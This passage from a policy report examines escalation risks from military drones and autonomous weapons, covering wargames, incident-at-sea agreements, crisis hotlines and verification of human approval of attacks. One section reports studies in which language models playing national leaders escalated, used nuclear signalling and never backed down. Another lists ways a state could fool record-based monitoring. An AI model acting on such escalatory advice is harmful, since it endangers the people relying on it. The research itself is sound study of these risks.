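Rivals may shoot down more drones if they expect milder reprisals, an effect Lin-Greenberg reports finding in another of his wargames. His later book, *The Remote Revolution*, describes the same problem for the drones' owners as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone or something else bears the consequences. According to Boston University's account of a talk about the book, he expects leaders to start confrontations more readily when they can send machines, making conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

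Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a rival shoots down two crewed aircraft in a decade, and each loss has a 50 percent chance of leading to a retaliatory strike, compared with 5 percent for each drone lost.

| Aircraft on patrol | Shoot-downs in a decade | Chance of a strike in reply | Expected strikes in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Drones, shot down equally often | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
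| Drones, shot down ten times as often | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Drones, shot down thirty times as often | 60 | 5% | 3 |

If losing a crewed aircraft is ten times as likely to lead to a strike as losing a drone, then using drones makes strikes less common as long as shoot-downs rise less than tenfold. The actual ratio is unknown and probably wouldn't stay constant, because later drone shoot-downs might be far more dangerous than early ones. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring stronger responses once the losses hamper military operations, and a state with few drones would reach that point sooner.

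This restraint also depends on people making the decision. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk, and in several of them someone argued against escalation. In the RAND game, the machines could respond before anyone had that discussion. If a navy programs its boats to return fire automatically, they will shoot even if its officers don't mind losing a boat. The two studies are therefore compatible, because people may choose not to escalate over the loss of a machine if they have time to decide, but fast autonomous responses could remove that time or prolong the fighting until someone dies.

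In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, the drone was also the target of the attack. If a rival's autonomous boat killed a government's sailors, that government would be in the position of the teams that lost a crew.

### After a machine kills by mistake

The largest wargame on an AI-enabled weapon dealt with such deaths, but from the side of the weapon's owner. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised a US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and the teams had to set rules for when a new AI-enabled weapon could fire. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so. They also varied how well its crew had trained.

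The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, killing Chinese militia members. Each team had to plan what to do next, facing a China that wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

China's attitude changed the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence against the argument that commanders will protect themselves by refusing to use weapons they distrust. If that were right, teams with the less accurate weapon should have set noticeably tighter rules. The evidence is weak because there were only roughly 24 teams on each side of the comparison. The game could reliably detect a jump from 30 to 70 percent of teams choosing an option, but might easily miss a smaller one.

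Teams that showed restraint early were more likely to show it later. After their own weapon misfired and killed people, 94 percent of the teams that had already acted aggressively did so again, compared with 65 percent of the teams that had started by trying to calm things down.

The journalist Joshua Keating played a Chinese military leader in a version of the game that the Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes an AI system in the game that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. If that means one wrong identification in 20, a fleet with 40 vessels around it should expect about two mistakes. Keating's group required a person to give the final order to fire, but the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans in the game.

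The malfunction was written into the scenario, so it isn't evidence that human approval fails. The players' caution is more informative. Keating says every group kept a person in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, despite assurances that the system was reliable. But the players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room, and a Chinese admiral who expected to lose a fleet might choose differently. In another scenario, RAND's players were willing to use greater autonomy as a threat.

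### What the public will accept

Ordinary people are also reluctant to delegate killing to machines. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the system was lethal and how autonomous it was. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

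This opposition is weaker than it sounds. People who thought AI was generally beneficial were much more willing to support its military use, as were people with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were more likely to oppose fully autonomous killing, but that objection was only weakly related to their views on military AI as a whole.

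Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were more supportive of it. The researchers suggest that some may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. That would resemble the security dilemma, in which fear of a technology becomes a reason to acquire it. The survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated, and the researchers didn't ask respondents why.

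In a survey experiment, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon made a mistake, while also blaming its designers and programmers. He was testing a common worry that nobody would take the blame. Leaders who expect their own public to blame them have a reason to be careful. But a rival government deciding whether to retaliate mainly judges intent, and leaders can be to blame for an attack they didn't intend.

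### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also let language models play the leaders in simulated crises to test what the models would advise or decide. A strike drone runs much narrower software, so aggressive choices by a language model are almost no evidence of how the drone would behave. Such choices matter if leaders or their staff start to rely on these models for advice.

The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), put five models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

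Payne, at King's College London, set three newer models against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that 95 percent of the games involved nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use, and 76 percent involved strategic nuclear threats. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever withdrew or gave in to its opponent, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

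The results depended heavily on whether the games had a deadline. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With one, Claude Sonnet 4 won only a third and GPT-5.2 won 75 percent. The simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told that the change was unintended. This is close to the problem of interpreting a stray shot, though the players were language models rather than frightened officials.

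Models aren't always more aggressive than people. In a Taiwan crisis game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team kept raising the stakes and signalling that it was willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively. Lamparth and colleagues also ran their game with three language models, and found that each model matched the human teams on some actions and differed on others. Telling the models that all the players were strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they chose, which is a good reason not to use them as substitutes for human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players, and concludes that we don't know what causes the escalation.

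### Which links have been tested

The strongest evidence concerns the response to a lost machine, and it is mostly reassuring. Randomised games and a survey of officers both found that people retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. There is also some evidence that this restraint makes rivals more willing to shoot drones down, which supports the claim that more machines will bring more incidents.

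The evidence for escalation at machine speed comes from one exploratory game, which is enough to justify planning for the danger but not to estimate how likely it is. No game described here tested whether competition makes militaries field weapons early or whether haste makes the weapons less reliable. The evidence for those links comes from the models and the engineering record. Horowitz objects that predictions of instability from AI generally make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will affect governments, and these experiments have barely examined those assumptions.

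The largest gap in this research is how people misread a rival's autonomous weapons. Players in the Hoover games knew that their own weapon had malfunctioned, and Lin-Greenberg's teams knew that Katunia had fired on purpose, so neither group had to decide whether a deadly shot from a rival's autonomous boat came from an order, a standing rule or a fault.

Researchers could test this with a game like Lin-Greenberg's. Every team would learn that a Chinese vessel had hit an American destroyer and killed three sailors, but half the teams would learn that the vessel had a crew and half that it was autonomous. If 80 percent of teams would strike back at a crewed vessel and 50 percent at an autonomous one, the researchers would need about 39 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With four players per team, they would need 312 experts, almost a hundred more than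 took part in the largest of these games.

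## Incident rules and crisis channels

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's ships and practised attacks. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped an American destroyer, the *Walker*, on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Nobody died, but a worse collision could have left the two nuclear powers disputing whether a captain had caused it deliberately.

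The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiators then needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated the subject as practical and kept it away from political attention. The US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972, and it is still in force between the United States and Russia.

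### What the two navies agreed

Under the terms, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), captains must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes. A ship watching one from the other side must keep far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. In 1973 the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to each other's non-military ships.

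Ships use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre near each other, and they warn other vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents. The navies also meet every year to review how the agreement is working, which lets officers discuss near misses in private and gives each side a regular chance to notice cheating. Without that chance, neither side has much reason to keep showing restraint.

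Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused. Each captain still has to judge what distance is safe, which makes the rule hard to turn into software.

### How much the agreement helped

The figures usually quoted are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement. They are rough, because neither navy has published a full list that would show whether both counts used the same definition. FAS quotes the US navy secretary, John Lehman, who said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he gave no numbers. Lehman was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet Union and had little reason to overstate the success of an agreement with it.

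A fall from 100 to 40 is far too large to be chance. How much of it the agreement caused depends on how often the ships met. If the growing Soviet fleet doubled the number of encounters, the risk of each one going wrong fell by 80 percent. If warmer relations in the 1970s halved the number, that risk fell by only 20 percent. The agreement probably helped, since it banned the stunts that had caused many of the scares, but nobody can say by how much.

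Collisions still happened while the agreement was in force. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine shadowing the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* collided with it, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea.

### Whether the rules cover craft with no crew

The 1972 agreement defines military aircraft as manned, so it excludes drones. Its definition of a warship follows the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which requires one to be "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline" (printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). An uncrewed boat might still qualify as a naval auxiliary, a looser category that includes supply ships.

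In June 1989 the chiefs of the American and Soviet armed forces signed a second agreement, on preventing dangerous military activities. It covers straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting operations in an agreed "special caution area", and interfering with command networks. Because it protects equipment as well as people, it fits drones better than the 1972 text does. Jamming a drone's control link could count as interfering with a command network if the drone might then crash into something.

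In 2014 the Pacific navies, including those of the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Zhao (2014), of China's National Defence University, explains in a presentation that a warship should keep a safe speed and a safe distance, which depends on visibility, the situation and how the ship handles. Under the code, captains should also avoid pointing weapons or fire-control radars at others. The code covers uncrewed aircraft, which it treats as naval aircraft, but it isn't clear whether it covers uncrewed boats. U.S. Pacific Fleet notes that the code isn't legally binding.

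China had long refused a bilateral deal with the United States because it would imply a Soviet-style rivalry, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, but it accepted one in November 2014. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) builds on the new naval code, the international collision regulations and a 1998 agreement, listed by FAS, that set up regular maritime safety talks. A 2015 supplement from the Department of Defense added rules for encounters between aircraft. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) notes that pilots have to follow these rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Pilots should also refrain from uncivil language and unfriendly gestures, a rule that is irrelevant to drones.

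| Agreement | Binding? | Uncrewed aircraft | Uncrewed boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, United States and Russia | Yes | No | Only if they count as naval auxiliaries |
| 1989, United States and Russia | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| 2014 naval code, Pacific navies | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 2014–15 rules, United States and China | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The ordinary collision regulations, which date from 1972, have a similar gap. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that their drafters had crewed ships in mind. For example, every vessel must keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers can dispute whether a camera and a microphone meet this requirement. The United States and China may not settle such questions easily. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese think tank SCSPI, accuses the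 US Navy of using its handbook for commanders to redefine the law on uncrewed and autonomous systems to its own advantage.

### An agreement for autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). States would agree on how autonomous craft should behave near one another, mainly in the air and at sea. They would share information about possible deployments in disputed areas, and their officers would consult when something went wrong, perhaps over a hotline. The main attraction of such rules is that a rival can see whether a boat keeps its distance, even though it can't see the boat's software.

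The two authors want rules that enforce themselves, so that breaking one hurts the side that breaks it. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for instance, teaches its enemies to fight to the death. Their example of a rule that failed is the old law on capturing merchant ships, which required submarines to surface, where they were easy to sink. Navies abandoned it in the First World War. A peacetime rule has much better prospects than a wartime one because obeying it is less dangerous. An uncrewed boat that keeps its distance in peacetime loses some good photographs but doesn't risk being sunk.

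A country could also announce on its own that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on first. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that the result could be stable if every country did this. But if one boat fires because of a fault, the others will return fire automatically. And a drone that destroys itself on its target never fires a shot, so a boat that waited for one would respond too late.

Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026 with a more modest version, a forum for sharing information about deployed systems that use machine learning. The forum could build on the maritime talks that the United States and China already hold. The idea has also drawn some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a retired colonel who doesn't speak for the government, recommended the 1972 agreement as a model in 2020. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Zhou wants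 the two countries to lead on rules for military AI.

Very little work has gone into the details of such an agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study whether one was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than on all previous days combined.

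### What the clauses might be

An uncrewed boat could carry a light, a painted mark or a radio beacon to show who owns it and whether it may fire without approval. This would make misreading less likely, because a captain who knew that a boat had standing permission to fire could take care not to trigger it. But a beacon also reveals the boat's position. One with a range of only five kilometres would reveal less, since a ship that close has often found the boat already. A bigger difficulty is that a navy might mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous to scare others off. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

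A minimum distance would make encounters less likely to go wrong, mostly by giving people more time. A boat approaching at 40 knots covers 500 metres in about 24 seconds, so a supervisor who needs a minute to look at the camera and decide would need a buffer of at least 1.2 kilometres. A navy that keeps its distance gives up close surveillance. A rival could also exploit the rule, because 20 boats in a line, each with a 500-metre buffer, would close a strait 20 kilometres wide to every ship that obeyed. The rule would therefore have to require the boats to make way for ships passing through.

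Navies could also agree on a few warnings that every autonomous boat must recognise, such as five short blasts of a whistle or a call on a set radio channel. A boat that received one would have to turn away and acknowledge it. This would reduce the risk of both dangerous encounters and misreading, since a boat that ignored the warning would probably be faulty or hostile. But a rival could drive boats out of an area by sending the warning all day. One solution is to let a boat resume its course once a person at its base has checked the situation.

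Recall on request would apply after a shot or a collision. Either government could ask the other to withdraw the type of craft involved, but would have to withdraw its own craft of that type at the same time. But autonomous craft are most useful where radio links fail, and a boat that is out of contact can't be recalled. If each boat had to check for orders every 30 minutes, a recall would take 15 minutes to arrive on average. Listening for a satellite broadcast doesn't give away a boat's position, but acknowledging the order does. Submarines would be harder to include, because they have to come near the surface to listen.

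A pause after first contact would interrupt the loop in which machines return one another's fire. After any shot or collision, every autonomous strike system nearby would stop attacking for ten minutes unless a person approved the attack. This resembles the five-second halt that steadied the market in the 2010 flash crash, except that each navy would have to build the halt into its own machines. This clause also has the largest drawback, because a country that attacked on purpose would gain ten minutes against slower opponents. Exempting interceptors from the pause would reduce that advantage. A fleet whose guns stopped 70 percent of incoming missiles would still lose about three boats to a salvo of ten, but a large navy can accept that loss to avoid a war.

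The last clause would require each side to return captured craft within, say, a week, regardless of who was in the right. China returned the American glider in less than a week in 2016, which ended the dispute. A guaranteed return would make seizures less rewarding and disputes easier to end, but the captor would have to give up whatever it hoped to learn from the craft. China may resist the clause. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* describes crisis simulations in which Chinese players were willing to let foreigners search for missing people in waters China claims, but not recover aircraft or vessels. A downed drone has no crew to search for, so its owner would lack the best argument for being let in.

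### When nobody answers

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet Union why, so that Moscow wouldn't think they were joining the fighting. Explaining a military movement before the other side can misread it is the best use of a hotline.

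The American and Chinese defence ministries took years to agree on a telephone link, concluding the deal in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out a slow procedure for using it. The side that wants to talk normally gives 48 hours' notice and makes a written proposal. The other side should answer within 24 hours, but may refuse. In a crisis either side can ask for a call without notice, but the text sets no shorter deadline for the answer, and the arrangement is voluntary.

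China has used that freedom. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down an uncrewed Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China refused and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had also cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

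Michael Swaine, who wrote the Quincy Institute manual after more than 15 years of simulations with Chinese participants, finds that Chinese leaders don't respond to a crisis until they have agreed on what caused it, what line to take and how they want it to end. American leaders tend to take the delay as a hostile act or deliberate obstruction, as they did after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. They also tend to ask early on for a call between presidents, which Swaine thinks can backfire by forcing China's president to take a hard line before the facts are known.

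A direct line between officers could avoid some of this if they used it to report facts rather than assign blame. A duty officer can say "our boats are turning north" without knowing who started the fight. Swaine recommends a link, staffed around the clock, between the American command in the Pacific and the operations department of the Chinese joint staff. It would reveal few secrets, though Chinese officers might fear punishment for saying anything their leaders hadn't approved.

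Even a working crisis line can fail to prevent deaths if one side denies that the forces involved are its own. In February 2018, American officers in Syria called their Russian counterparts about a column advancing on a base where American troops were stationed. The Russians said the men weren't theirs. American aircraft then killed a large number of them, including many Russian mercenaries. The denial may have helped prevent a wider clash, since Moscow could hardly retaliate for forces it had disowned.

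### The agreements of September 2026

Military contacts between the United States and China have improved since their low point in 2023. The two defence chiefs agreed in November 2025 to set up channels for defusing problems, according to The Watch. Officers from the two countries met in Honolulu in May for their regular maritime safety talks (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). In July a Pentagon official described communication as "stronger than it has been in years", though he was addressing guests at the Chinese embassy (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

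After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments also said they would create a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on military crisis communication and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) adds that they would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible".

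Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations in mid-November, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian magazine *Profil* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days later and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December neither government had announced signing the memorandum, and there was no public report of anyone using the AI channel.

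It is also unclear whether the AI channel covers weapons. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House didn't explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Treasury, not the Pentagon, led the preparations, which suggests that weapons weren't the negotiators' main concern. If a drone boat fired by mistake, that could be an AI incident, a military incident or both. Officials should agree in advance which line to use in such a case, or they could spend the first hour of a crisis deciding.

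### One shot, with and without the rules

Suppose again that a software fault causes an uncrewed Chinese boat to fire a missile at an American destroyer near Taiwan, killing three sailors. The table compares two invented accounts of the incident, from the attack to its settlement. The first assumes today's arrangements, and the second adds a pause, a recall clause, a line between duty officers and a promise to return wreckage.

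| Time after the shot | Today's arrangements | With the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | The destroyer sinks two nearby Chinese boats. Three others return fire automatically and kill 20 more sailors | Machines on both sides stop attacking. The destroyer keeps its missile defences on |
| 10 minutes | American aircraft take off to find the remaining boats | Duty officers speak. China orders its boats away, and the Americans pull back theirs |
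| 1 hour | Washington has asked for a call. Beijing is still working out what happened | Most of the boats have left. Beijing still hasn't explained the shot |
| 1 day | Beijing agrees to talk. Both countries have sent more warships | The defence ministers speak |
| Later | A third country brokers a ceasefire after several days of fighting. The two sides never agree on who started it | Engineers examine the boat's records. China pays compensation after some months |

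The settlement in the right-hand column has a precedent. Seven months after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the building, on top of $4.5 million for the victims, although China never accepted the American explanation for the bombing.

Much of the benefit here comes from recalling the boats, because it gives the Americans evidence about whether the shot was intended. In the earlier example, seeing the boats leave lowered their estimate that it was intended from 83 to 44 percent. An agreement under which both sides pull back should make an innocent government less afraid to comply. If that raised its chance of withdrawing its boats from 60 to 90 percent, while a guilty government's stayed at 10 percent, seeing the boats leave would lower the estimate to 34 percent instead.

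But an agreement also makes a failure to withdraw more damning. Boats that stayed would raise the estimate from 83 to 91 percent without an agreement and to 98 percent with one, even if they stayed because China couldn't reach them by radio. A recall clause is therefore dangerous for any craft that can't reliably receive orders. Negotiators should either leave such craft out or require them to return on their own after a set time without contact.

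The boat's records would matter more later on. To show that nobody had edited its log, each boat could regularly transmit a short code computed from it. If anyone changed the log afterwards, the code would no longer match. This wouldn't prove that the log was accurate when recorded, and each transmission could reveal the boat's position.

Even in the better version, three sailors are dead and an American president has to explain why the navy didn't shoot back. The pause would last under the political pressure only if both publics had reason to believe it had prevented something worse.

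### States that want friction

Safety rules help crews who want to avoid a collision, but China often wants American crews near its coast to feel at risk, so that they will come less often. The 2014 rules didn't stop the intercepts that the Pentagon complained about in 2023. Swaine reports that in the official talks, Chinese officers have resisted improving crisis management alone and want to discuss the American policies that they think cause crises. In their view, making American patrols safer makes them easier to continue. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, quoted by Marine Link, says the naval code is meant only to avert accidents by reckless or overly assertive captains in open waters.

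Incident rules would not stop deliberate harassment, but they could prevent accidents. Suppose there are 20 incidents a year, of which 8 are deliberate, and new rules prevent three-quarters of the other 12. The total would fall by 45 percent, to 11, even if China's intentions did not change. A state that uses limited friction to send a careful message also has an interest in keeping its machines from going further than it planned, because that would distort the message.

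The rules also raise the share of incidents that are deliberate, from 40 percent to 73 percent. A navy would then be more likely to assume that any given incident was intended, and so to misread the three remaining accidents. The rules on conduct therefore need a channel for explaining accidents, or they will lose part of their benefit.

### Machines faster than a telephone

Autonomous systems that react to each other within seconds could finish a fight before officials could speak by phone, and the 2015 procedure gives a defence ministry a day to answer a request for a call. Only safeguards built into the systems beforehand can stop such a fight, for example a pause or a limit on how many shots they may fire without approval.

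A fight between autonomous systems would become a war only if people sent in other forces. That leaves time for a call between the two sides if somebody answers, as Indian and Pakistani officers did in May 2025.

The most important delay between the United States and China is political. A faster line wouldn't have helped Austin in February 2023, because China had decided not to answer. If the new memorandum only adds another line, it won't solve that problem. It would help much more if it committed both militaries to answer within minutes of a shot or collision, and let duty officers share basic facts without waiting for their leaders to agree on who was to blame.

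## Limits on the weapons and how to verify them

Incident rules govern how a navy's machines should behave near a rival's, but they don't limit what it may build or deploy. Limits on the weapons themselves would restrict what they may do without a person, what they may attack, where they may go, how far they can travel, how long they may operate unsupervised or how many a state may have. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the expert group in Geneva, says that states should restrict the types of target a system can attack by itself and the number, duration and area of such attacks. It sets no figures and creates no body to check compliance.

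### What each limit would change

A rule that a person must approve each attack would mainly reduce misreading and escalation. If an uncrewed Chinese boat could fire only on an operator's order, the Americans would know that a shot hadn't come from a standing rule, and two groups of boats couldn't trade fire faster than their operators could approve it. The rule wouldn't affect how often boats meet, and people can still approve a mistaken attack, as happened on the *Vincennes*. Militaries would also give up a lot, because a craft that lost its radio link could no longer attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) would exempt supervised weapons that intercept incoming missiles and shells to protect people.

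The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to forbid autonomous attacks on people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such attacks would almost always risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The use of other objects can change, so a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. The draft before the group in Geneva that summer contained neither rule.

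These two rules could save many lives in a war, but they would do little to stop an incident from escalating into war. A destroyer is military by nature, so an autonomous boat could sink one and kill 300 sailors without breaking either rule. The same is true of a drone that destroyed an early-warning radar or a mobile nuclear launcher. Protecting nuclear forces would require a separate rule against attacking them, and the weapon would have to be able to identify the protected targets. A ban on sinking submarines that carry nuclear missiles wouldn't work for an underwater drone that can't distinguish them from attack submarines. It would be simpler to forbid autonomous attacks on all submarines and to bar autonomous weapons from the areas around missile fields and warning radars.

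Closing an area to armed autonomous craft reduces encounters there, but it doesn't make the craft more reliable or slow the race to build them, and they may meet somewhere else. A cap on numbers also reduces encounters. In the earlier example of two fleets mixing at random in a strait, cutting each side from 60 boats to 20 would reduce the expected incidents from 3.2 a year to 0.35. But the behavior of each remaining boat would be as hard to interpret as before, and both navies might send all 20 to the same disputed reef.

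Limiting a weapon's range can make it more clearly defensive, which Jervis thought would ease the security dilemma and so the pressure to field weapons early. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a drone that flies only 100 kilometres could defend either coast without reaching the other, unless it was launched from a ship.

A time limit on unsupervised missions reduces both the harm a faulty weapon can do before somebody corrects it and the number of unsupervised encounters. In the same imaginary strait, a boat left alone for a day sweeps 2.4 percent of the water, while one left alone for half an hour sweeps 0.05 percent. But if the rule is carelessly written, an operator could satisfy a half-hour limit by tapping a button every 29 minutes without looking at the screen. A time limit also would not help in a fight that lasts one minute.

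### Why software is so hard to verify

Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" (quoted in *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt, 2021). This standard allows small violations to go unnoticed, as long as large ones are detected before the cheater benefits from them.

Autonomy does badly on this test, because a drone's owner can change its software as soon as the inspectors have left. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the software update problem. Militaries also have ordinary reasons to make software easy to swap. In February 2026 the US Air Force publicly validated a common design that lets one company's autonomy program run on another company's combat drone, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by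 Design II* (2026).

A permanent inspector wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone who can read the code can learn how to defeat the weapon. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this kind of conflict between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) recounts their argument that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state.

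Nuclear inspectors could work around a similar problem by measuring something physical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. But there is no proven instrument for determining from outside which program a drone is running.

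### Sealed records of who approved an attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack that a person approved it. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the video on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander responsible. The state keeps this record. A device called a glass box, because its design is public, uses the record to compute a code called a hash and stores it with the time. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fires. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, and can ask for the full record if they suspect that a machine acted alone.

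A hash is a number of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a hash of 256 binary digits whether the file holds one word or a day of video. Changing one digit of the file changes about half the digits of the hash, in a pattern nobody can predict. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file, or to find another file with the same hash. Finding a file to match a given hash by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

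A hash therefore works like a sealed envelope. The inspector can't read the record, and the state can't change it without being caught. When the state later supplies the record, the inspector runs the formula on it, and if the result matches the hash collected months earlier, the record is the original. If a short record contains only "approved" or "not approved", an inspector could identify it early by hashing both phrases and checking which one matches. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before computing the hash.

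*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that the organisation wait months, though probably not much more than a year, before examining attack records, so that they no longer help an enemy. It would select attacks at random or because they looked suspicious. A drone that destroys itself on its target would transmit its data first. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks.

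Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without approval, and the organisation checks 100 at random. It has an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If only two attacks lacked approval, the chance falls to 19 percent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose a habit of unapproved attacks than a single decisive one. Checks prompted by suspicion could help catch the single attack, but governments may not ask for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

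A state could cheat in several ways. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true to begin with. Software could press the button and generate a video of human hands doing it. A real operator could approve each target within half a second. The state could claim that the enemy had destroyed the records, or use weapons it had never registered. Even if all these methods failed, a navy that switched its boats to autonomous fire on the first day of a war over Taiwan might win before anyone asked for its records, so the scheme fails Nitze's test where it matters most. Altmann acknowledges that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study.

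The records would be more useful after a single unexplained shot in peacetime. Altmann suggests that states could begin without a treaty by depositing their hashes with a trusted intermediary. A government accused of ordering an attack could then release its record within days.

### Inspecting the machine

Harack and colleagues also consider restricting the hardware. A state could show inspectors that a drone's computer has no connection to its trigger, so that only a signal from outside can fire the weapon. The state could cheat by adding the connection later. It could also have software at a distant base send the signal, but jamming would still stop the drone from firing, so the state would gain much less this way.

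Alternatively, the state could show that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. A weak computer might rule out good image recognition, but crude autonomy needs very little computing power. The Israeli Harpy, for example, dates from around 1990 and finds radars by following their signals. A cheater could also replace the computer after the inspection.

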